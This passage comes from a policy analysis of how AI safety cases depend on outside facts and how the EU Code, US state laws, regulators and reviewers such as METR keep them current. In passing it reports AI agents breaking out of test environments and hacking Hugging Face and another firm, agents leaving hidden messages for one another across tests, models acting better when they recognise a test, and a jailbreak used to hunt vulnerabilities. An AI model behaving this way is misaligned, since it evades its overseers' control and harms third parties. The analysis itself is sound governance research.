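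The Code's recitals give some support to the generous reading. In them, signatories recognise that they should assess systemic risks continuously, and they accept that the whole text should be read in light of its purpose so that it remains "future-proof". The AI Office could rely on this if it wanted signatories to follow the market between releases. But a developer that preferred the narrow reading could point to Measure 1.2, which lists three other kinds of information but leaves out information about the market.

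### When an update falls due

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the justification. Some examples concern changes to the model or to how people use it. Others can arise while the model stays the same: a condition the signatory listed comes true, a serious incident or near miss involves a similar model, or new developments cast doubt on earlier tests or make much better ones possible.

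Suppose a signatory relies on the network premise when it releases a model on 1 March, and on 10 May another company publishes a model that can guide a novice through such a break-in. The signatory has grounds for an update if it listed this possibility among its conditions, and probably even if it didn't, because the last of the Code's examples covers anything else that suggests the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

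The Code therefore goes further than Anthropic's policy. If a rival's release materially undermined Anthropic's justification for one of its models, Anthropic would have to send the AI Office an update without waiting for the next scheduled Risk Report.

The Code covers some external premises better than others. It covers test methods best. Evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test would plainly undermine the "external validity" of earlier evaluations, which the Code gives as a ground for updating. It also covers new attacks on the signatory's own model reasonably well. It suggests research into the abilities of rival models, mainly before release. It does not mention rivals' safeguards, though an incident involving a similar model might reveal that they are weak. Few of the suggested monitoring methods would show that stolen identities had become cheaper or that hospitals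 were taking longer to fix their software.

Timing is a bigger weakness. A signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, but the Code gives no number of days. The Code does set deadlines for initial reports of serious incidents. A signatory has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five if its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

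The starting point is also a problem, because a signatory that hasn't tested the new model or read anyone else's test of it may honestly not know that its premise has failed. Its commercial staff will probably know on 10 May that a competitor has released something. Finding out whether that model can guide a novice through an intrusion takes work, and the company gets little credit for doing it. If the model can, the company must repeat its full assessment, except for any parts that still hold, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If an independent tester published a result, it would be much harder for the company to say it did not know.

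### The six-monthly update and its waiver

Signatories must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model among their most capable on the market. This regular deadline ought to catch what a developer has failed to notice. In the example, the update would be due by 1 September. But signatories need not send one if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.

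This waiver applies in the wrong case for external premises. It also removes the scheduled full assessment, which would have included the next scheduled look at the market. The signatory in the example could reach 1 September without having to update anything, because nobody had checked whether an update was needed. The AI Office might argue that the new model counts as a change in affordances, since the Code's list of affordances and other risk sources begins with access to tools, "including other AI models". The developer would probably reply that affordances are what a model has been given, and that a developer can't be responsible for what an attacker runs alongside the model.

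Signatories are also excused if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similar to, or safer than, a "safe reference model" for every systemic risk. The second exception can delay the response to outside events. If a reference model loses that status, for instance because its risks no longer look acceptable, the signatory has six months to find another or bring the dependent model under the full rules. Models that are no longer among a company's most capable have no six-monthly deadline, although people may still be using them and the assumptions behind them are older.

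The gap is narrower for large developers than this suggests, because they release new models often. Each release normally requires a new assessment, and the information they gather about the outside world is by definition relevant to several models. If the market analysis for a July release shows what the May model can do, the company has become aware of it and needs to update the report on its March model too. A developer that releases one model and then nothing for a year is more likely to miss the change.

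Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to assess their Framework, the general document that describes how they manage systemic risks, at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, even if the model has not changed. They must do it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework or their adherence to it. Such grounds include serious incidents with similar models and safeguards that have become much less effective for any reason.

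This helps, but the assessment covers the company's procedures. A signatory could conclude the following March that its procedures were sound without checking whether a particular premise in a Model Report still held. But it would have to check whether it had followed those procedures. If they included keeping track of rivals, it would struggle to explain why it had overlooked a model released almost ten months earlier.

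Industry has objected that six-monthly reporting is not risk-based. The objection has some merit, since the passage of six months is not evidence of danger, and rewriting a report about a harmless change takes staff time away from more useful work. But the Code already allows for this. The deadline applies only to a company's most capable models, and signatories can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The recitals make the level of detail proportionate to the risk, and smaller companies may write shorter reports.

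The waiver for unchanged models is part of that reply, but it is risk-based only if the risk comes from the model alone. A more consistent approach would be to recheck each premise as often as it is likely to change. For an unchanged model, the AI Office could accept a short statement from the company that it had checked its listed conditions and they still held. This would take far less work than a new Model Report, and the company could no longer claim ignorance of conditions it had just told the AI Office it had checked.

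### A security duty that depends on other people's models

The Code itself also contains an external premise. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

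The exemption can begin when another company publishes a better model, even if the signatory does nothing. The Code also doesn't define inferiority, so it is unclear whether a model counts as inferior if it trails a free one on most tests but is better at virology. A signatory that relies on the exception for similarly safe models must justify this in its Model Report, but the Code does not expressly require signatories to justify a claim of inferiority. Article 55 still requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, so an exempt company can't leave its model unprotected if that would be inadequate.

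As with marginal risk, the developer has a good reason to watch the market here, because finding a strong open model can save it money.

For models that do need protection, signatories must guard against a group of attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This premise is unusually precise about the attackers' number and budget, but the same ten people can do more with each generation of AI tools. A signatory could therefore meet its goal one year and miss it the next, even if its security hasn't changed.

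### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 deals with the conflict of interest between selling a model and judging its risks. Signatories must assign responsibility for managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it, and checking that it is adequate. The Code presumes that one arrangement is enough, though companies may choose another. In that arrangement, the executives who run research or products also manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so and is responsible for risk assessments, and must not also run research or product development. A board committee oversees the whole process, and an internal audit function, with outside help where appropriate, reports on whether it works.

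Under this arrangement, the head of product would not decide alone how hard to look for a rival's unguarded model or a new jailbreak. But the chief risk officer still works for a company that loses money when a release is delayed, and usually reports to the same chief executive as the head of product.

The arrangement also doesn't assign anyone to watch the outside world. The product team may know the most about competitors and the risk team the most about what the Model Report assumes, so a premise can fail without either team realizing it. Signatories could avoid this by naming an owner for each condition they list under Measure 7.2. This would be a small addition, since their Framework must already say how they allocate responsibility for managing risk.

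### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states take a lighter approach. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill that became SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". California enacted it in September 2025, and its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the form set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois act takes much from the other two laws, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

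In all three states, the main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. In Illinois, the framework and release duties are in a section whose first listed duty begins on 1 January 2028.

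| | The Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Model Report every six months for the most capable models, unless waived; Framework every 12 months | Framework every year | Framework every year, with the framework duty starting in 2028 |
| What else prompts a new look | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds | A new or substantially modified model, plus any triggers the developer chooses | The same |
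| Independent audit of compliance | Internal audit, with external assurance as appropriate | None required by the review provisions | Every year from 2028 |
| Does outside change oblige a developer to reassess? | Yes, if the developer is aware of it and it is material | Only if the developer's framework makes it a trigger | The same |

The state laws require a developer's framework to describe how the company will revisit and update it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". A developer could include a competitor's release or a new universal jailbreak among these criteria. It could also list only changes to its own models, as Anthropic largely does in its voluntary policy, and the statutes don't require a broader list. California requires a state department, rather than developers, to review recent developments every year and recommend whether the law's definitions need changing.

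The most frequent requirement applies to models that companies use internally. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the other schedule, while in New York the state office must agree to it. Three months is short enough to catch many outside changes, but this requirement only makes developers send summaries of their assessments, and the statutes do not list the outside facts those assessments should cover.

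The definition of catastrophic risk does depend on outside facts. All three states exclude the risk from information a model provides if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answers on the grounds that a rival's model would give the same ones. Like Anthropic's 2023 baseline, this restriction helps with the boiling-frog problem.

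The baseline of public information still moves when new information appears somewhere other than a foundation model. If a scientific journal publishes a dangerous method, a model's ability to explain that method may no longer count as a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether a model's answer counts as public information if someone posts it on an open website. A developer might argue that it does because the website is not a foundation model, even though an AI system produced the answer. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if hacking manuals are public.

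All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This may discourage a company from repeating an old safety claim after it learns that a premise has failed. It does much less to make the company correct the original claim. A claim that was reasonable in March does not become dishonest when a competitor's new model undermines it in May, and the laws do not expressly require the company to withdraw it.

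A trigger that a developer chooses for itself can still have legal force. In New York, if a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the Code but also on sources that include SB 53, which suggests a company could write one framework for both Europe and the United States. A company that copied the Code's outside triggers into the framework it publishes under New York law could face a penalty there for ignoring them.

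From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check this kind of promise. They must have no financial interest in the developer and have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Each year they will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, including its duty to follow its own framework. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the audit "relatively modest", because it checks whether the company followed its published framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. An auditor could find that a developer had ignored a jailbreak it promised to act on, but would have much less to check if the developer had promised only to review its framework once a year.

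The NYU Stern Center concludes that the audits will serve their purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. However, the penalties give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promises to reassess its models within 30 days of a stronger open release could miss that deadline, a risk its competitor avoids by promising only to "consider relevant developments."

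## What do regulators monitor themselves?

A vague framework would matter less if the regulator that received it also monitored rival models, attackers and test methods itself. The EU AI Office can see the most, because it can compare confidential reports from several competing developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand more information from them. California and New York receive far less information. The US federal government has no equivalent law on frontier models, but in June 2026 it got two companies to hold back new models.

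### What reaches the AI Office

Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office each Model Report without redactions, unless a national security law requires redactions. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A small team could read reports from that many companies side by side.

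The reports are useful for monitoring external premises partly because they include forecasts. In each one, the company describes in general terms its plans for developing the model over the next six months and how its later models may differ in capability. In its Framework, it also estimates when it will first exceed the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. Each company defines its own tiers, so the AI Office's staff would have to translate between them. But they could discover, for example, that three developers all expect a similar jump by spring, while each developer knows only its own plans. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, and the AI Office may have some of that information.

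Measure 7.5 of the Code also requires a signatory to tell the AI Office whether its model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape" in ways that matter for managing risk. The Code's examples include a much more efficient architecture, scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, techniques that make it easier to train a model across scattered computers, and written reasoning that has become harder for humans to follow. This information is valuable because it arrives early and could overturn other companies' assumptions. A more efficient architecture, for example, could change how soon a rival should expect open models to catch up. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 extra business days to submit the full report, but it must still send the Measure 7.5 information without delay.

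The measure covers only changes that the signatory's own model causes, so it doesn't require a signatory to report somebody else's breakthrough. The information also comes with the Model Report, which is due when a model goes on the market, so the AI Office may not hear for months about a discovery made with an unreleased model. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are discoveries of this kind.

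### Must the AI Office warn other developers?

The Code doesn't oblige the AI Office to pass information from one developer to the others. This matters most for serious incidents, because one company's incident can oblige another to update its Model Report. The first company reports the incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but not to its competitors. Signatories should follow the press, research papers and incident databases, so they will probably learn of any incident that becomes public. If an incident stays confidential, the AI Office may be the only body that can tell that a competitor's Model Report is out of date. The competitor has no "reasonable grounds to believe" that its report needs updating, because it doesn't know about the incident.

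The AI Office can't simply forward what signatories tell it, because it must handle that information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential business information. However, the article allows authorities to issue warnings, so the AI Office could announce, without naming its source, that developers should no longer assume that freely available models can't guide a novice through breaking into a company network. Signatories have accepted that the Code should be read in line with the AI Office's guidance, and a company that still relied on that assumption after the warning could hardly say it didn't know. But there are so few companies at the frontier that readers might guess whose confidential report prompted the warning.

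The signatories already meet regularly in a Signatory Taskforce, where such news could come up. They set it up to help them apply the Code consistently, and the AI Office chairs it. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) that at the meeting of 17 July 2026 the AI Office explained how companies can use information about real-world use to supplement their pre-release tests. Such information can correct a premise about who misuses models and how, but each company sees only its own users. Combining the companies' findings would show whether attackers banned by one company were moving to another.

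The participants also discussed marginal-risk clauses like those Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It can also check the factual claim on which such a clause depends. A company that says its rival's safeguards are weak is usually relying on public information and its own tests, whereas the AI Office may have the rival's unredacted description of those safeguards and their limitations. The check is harder when the rival is DeepSeek or Alibaba, which haven't signed the Code. According to CADE, the meeting dealt with how to follow the Code, not with news about particular models.

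### Staff, experts and contractors

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. They thought highly of the staff but said there were too few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time. They recommended a foresight unit, an AI safety unit of 100 people and a total of 200 people to implement the Act. Before the enforcement powers began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of them had technical backgrounds, but the unit was less than half the recommended size.

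The Commission has since bought some of the missing capacity. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six contracts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical harms. Each of these includes regular briefings on new models, sources of risk, incidents, safeguards and ways of drawing out a model's abilities. These topics match most of the external premises in safety cases. The sixth contract provides software for testing AI agents.

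The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. FAR.AI (2026) says in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that its work will last three years. If the other contracts run as long, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year on all six contracts. The briefings are only one of six tasks in each risk contract, alongside holding workshops, building tests and attacking models to find their weaknesses. This is a small budget for following a field where several companies release new models every few months. The tender is still an answer to the "nobody's job" complaint, because contractors now have to do some of the scanning.

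However, the contractors brief the Commission, not the developers whose safety cases depend on the results. The Commission will also keep the new tests private. This is sensible, because a company can't prepare its model for a test it has never seen, but it also stops developers from using the tests to check their own premises.

The AI Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whose tasks include alerting it to systemic risks. An alert needs a simple majority of the Panel. It allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate models and request changes, and can lead it to designate a model as posing systemic risk (Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* sets out the procedure). Each alert must include the facts, the reasons for it and contact details for the developer concerned, so the procedure suits cases where a particular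 company has released a dangerous model better than changes with no developer to name, such as stolen identities becoming cheaper or researchers discrediting a widely used testing method.

The Panel also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the Panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no Panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months. The Panel has been more active since then, and on 9 October it held a special meeting about models that had escaped human control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

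The AI Office, the Panel and the contractors all recruit from a small field, so their advice may be less independent of one another's than it looks. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, also sits on the Panel. Such overlaps are hard to avoid if the Commission wants people who understand frontier models, and the experts publish declarations of interest.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

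The AI Office's first big cases concern events that others discovered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. That disclosure prompted a search in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own.

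Borak (2026) reported at the end of August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and made formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

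So far the AI Office has reacted to what a victim and two companies made public. That doesn't show that the office can't find problems itself, because the attacks came from inside American companies and the Commission had no power to demand answers until 2 August. OpenAI hadn't noticed everything either. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another across separate tests since May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. Regulators will rarely learn of such problems before the company does.

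But regulators could spread the news more quickly. In early August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had also hacked into another company during a test. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, a spokesperson attributed this to the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. An outside firm, Irregular, had worked with both companies. Any developer that used the firm and assumed its test environments were sealed had reason to check that assumption at once. Anthropic's public statement was enough to warn other developers. If Anthropic had reported the fault only to a regulator, they would have depended on the regulator to tell them.

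The August requests may also have served as a warning. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen later said one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company that receives such a question learns what worries the AI Office and has to examine its own systems to answer. Warning developers this way is slow and indirect, but it reaches many of them at once without revealing any company's secrets.

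Companies have good reason to answer regulators. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the EU can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. A developer that refuses to provide information or access to a model risks a fine of up to 1 per cent or €7.5 million. In principle, a company with something serious to hide might prefer the smaller fine, though its refusal would attract attention.

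The law's reach is less certain. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption protects most internal testing, the AI Office will find it harder to ask any developer about its unreleased models, which are the models rival developers know least about.

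### What California and New York receive

California's SB 53 gives most of this work to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives summaries of developers' assessments of internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. In California, critical safety incidents include catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. All of this information concerns the developer's own model. A rival's release does not count as an incident, and neither does a new jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause serious harm.

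Starting in 2027, California's office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, must also publish annual reports. These may help legislators see whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will do little for a developer that needs to know whether its safety case still holds, because the developer would learn of a failure up to a year late and without the details. California's office may send individual incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. The law does not list other developers as recipients, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests.

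The states may also depend on others to notice when developers break the rules. In July 2026, a watchdog group, The Midas Project, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without publishing the required transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Anyone could see online that the report was missing, but checking whether the premises in a published document are still true takes much more expertise, and SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to do it.

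### The federal government's requests and its unpublished framework

The US government has acted faster than the EU, though less predictably. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government barred people who are not US citizens from using Fable 5 or its less restricted relative, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that Amazon had reportedly discovered a jailbreak that made Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the government on a better way to detect and block jailbreak attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

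This is a rare example of an outside discovery leading quickly to action on a model already in use. Within three weeks of the release, Amazon found the problem, the government judged it serious and Anthropic changed its safeguards. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the discovery meant. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. There was no public standard for settling this marginal-risk argument. Anthropic later asked for a shared industry framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

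The government was less strict with OpenAI. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, then released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become the long-term default, and both companies wanted a predictable process.

By early August the White House had a framework for reviewing frontier AI models before release, but it didn't plan to publish it. Companies can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days of government review of its cybersecurity capabilities. Officials explained the details to major AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Reports suggested that the framework applied to models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but didn't clearly define either term. It initially left out models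 that anyone can download, although officials were soon considering whether to include them.

Because the framework is secret, nobody else can rely on it. If the government finds that a new model can break into well-defended networks, that is important evidence about other developers' external premises. A smaller developer that wasn't at the meeting doesn't know what the government tests, what it counts as dangerous, or what it found, and neither does a bank or hospital that wants to know whether attackers have become more capable. An unexplained delay before a release may hint that officials are worried, but nobody can use it as evidence in a safety case.

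The government has some good reasons for secrecy. Attackers could learn from a published test which abilities to look for, and companies could train their models to pass it. But this doesn't justify hiding the whole process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a sceptic of regulation, said there may be good reason to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, also criticised the secrecy, arguing that the rules can't constrain companies unless outsiders know what they are. The government could publish its definitions and a short conclusion about each model while keeping the test questions secret.

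The framework may also leave officials poorly informed about unreleased models. It reportedly encourages companies to wait until a model is almost ready for release before sharing it, and employees must stop using that version once it is shared. A company that depends on its best model for research therefore has a strong reason to share it late, so the government could learn about a new ability months after the company's staff started using it.

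### Why regulators look, and why they may not

A regulator makes no money when a company releases a model, so unlike the company, it has no commercial reason to search harder for a rival's unguarded model than for a new jailbreak. It can also compare developers and require them to answer questions. These are strong reasons to give regulators a large part of the monitoring.

The regulator, by contrast, mostly knows what companies tell it. The AI Office can evaluate models itself and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But those channels are for reporting breaches of the law, and an external premise can fail without anyone breaking the law. A safety unit of about 40 people also can't retest every model whenever a competitor releases a new one. The drafters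 of the Code suggested that the AI Office copy the UK AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than governments usually do and approaches candidates directly.

Political pressure can distort a regulator's judgement, as commercial pressure distorts a developer's. The European Commission wants to control the risks of American models and to reduce Europe's dependence on them. After the US restrictions in June, Virkkunen said the dispute showed the need for "technological sovereignty", while the Commission warned that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The US administration already had a strained relationship with Anthropic when it restricted Fable 5. Outsiders could not confirm whether officials had acted purely on the evidence, because the government had published no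 criteria. Published criteria would protect regulators from unfair suspicion and companies from unfair treatment.

Regulators can also expect criticism whatever they do. If they miss a danger, people will ask why they did nothing. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response had been "silence" (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). If regulators raise a false alarm, the company loses weeks of sales, and if the alarm was justified, they can seldom prove what they prevented. Officials may be safest waiting until a company discloses a problem, since nobody can then call it a false alarm. The European cases fit this pattern, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the AI Office had only just received its powers.

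The objection that regulators' procedures are slow is fair for some of their work but not all of it. An investigation that could cost a company billions should be slow, because the company deserves a chance to defend itself. A warning that an assumption looks doubtful doesn't accuse anyone, and if it is wrong, developers lose a few days rechecking their safety cases, which is much less disruptive than suspending a model worldwide. Regulators could therefore issue warnings on much weaker evidence than they need for a fine or a ban, though neither the Code nor SB 53 requires them to do so.

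## Can government institutes and independent reviewers check the premises?

Even a warning needs evidence, and regulators won't always find it themselves. Government institutes test new models, and independent reviewers look for faults in developers' arguments. Both lack the developer's commercial reasons for avoiding bad news, but they depend on the developer for access and can't force the developer to act.

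### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August report. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They were less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and by its alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable aims.

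Agreement on those grounds doesn't last long, because reviewers have to reconsider it for every stronger model. The review came out on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date it describes. By then METR had tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, and published a summary on 22 September, according to METR's *Updates*.

The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. They thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would suggest, because they had read examples that the company left out of the public version. Readers can't check this judgment without those examples.

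Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The bigger limitation is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could test its reasoning, but would have noticed a false statement about the outside world only if they already knew the facts.

Reviews like these can lead a developer to rewrite its argument. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published an original and an updated version of that review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. In March, METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

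A review can help before the reviewer has read anything. In August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that its earlier scan of about 141,000 had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the missed transcripts contained a fourth case of a model breaking into a real system, after the three the company had disclosed in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

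### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR had much better access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative. How close the figure is to two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research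 depends on a doubling.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then made its own estimate, judging that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by either 1.3 times or three times the old pace. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) left out these qualifications and said that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

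For every developer except Anthropic, Anthropic's pace of progress is an outside assumption. Another developer might write a safety case meant to last six months and assume that Anthropic will keep improving at its old rate. If METR is right, Anthropic will make as much progress in those six months as the developer expected in about a year, at least on well-specified tasks.

That developer can read METR's conclusion but can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, and METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the redactions keep the evidence from the companies whose premises depend on it. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

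Confidentiality may also cause a problem as METR works with more companies. In October it published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. A reviewer with inside access to two companies may learn something at one that shows a premise in the other's safety case is false, and be unable to tell anyone.

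### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. This is a good rule because the executives can't prevent a review by insisting that the redactions are minor. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report.

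It isn't clear whether the next report will meet the first condition. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its automated-research threshold, it based this on models it expected, not on any current one. The review rule applies when Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The company could therefore say that the threshold has been met and still treat the next review as optional.

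Anthropic chooses the reviewers, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not have family members, partners or housemates at the company.

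The reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and it may require this later.

Under the policy, reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They must also assess the redactions. A reviewer can publish anything that isn't confidential, so it could publicly object that a premise about rivals is out of date. But the policy doesn't require reviewers to look for such premises, and a month leaves little time to test other companies' models. Anthropic could easily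 improve this by asking reviewers which outside facts would change their verdict, which would at least give whoever monitors those facts afterwards a list to work from.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Like the audits Illinois will require from 2028, this review covers compliance but not whether the company's judgements were right.

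### Reviewing Google DeepMind's case from outside

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case, published in April 2026, shows how far outside reviewers can get with little help from the developer. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but contact was otherwise limited. The reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

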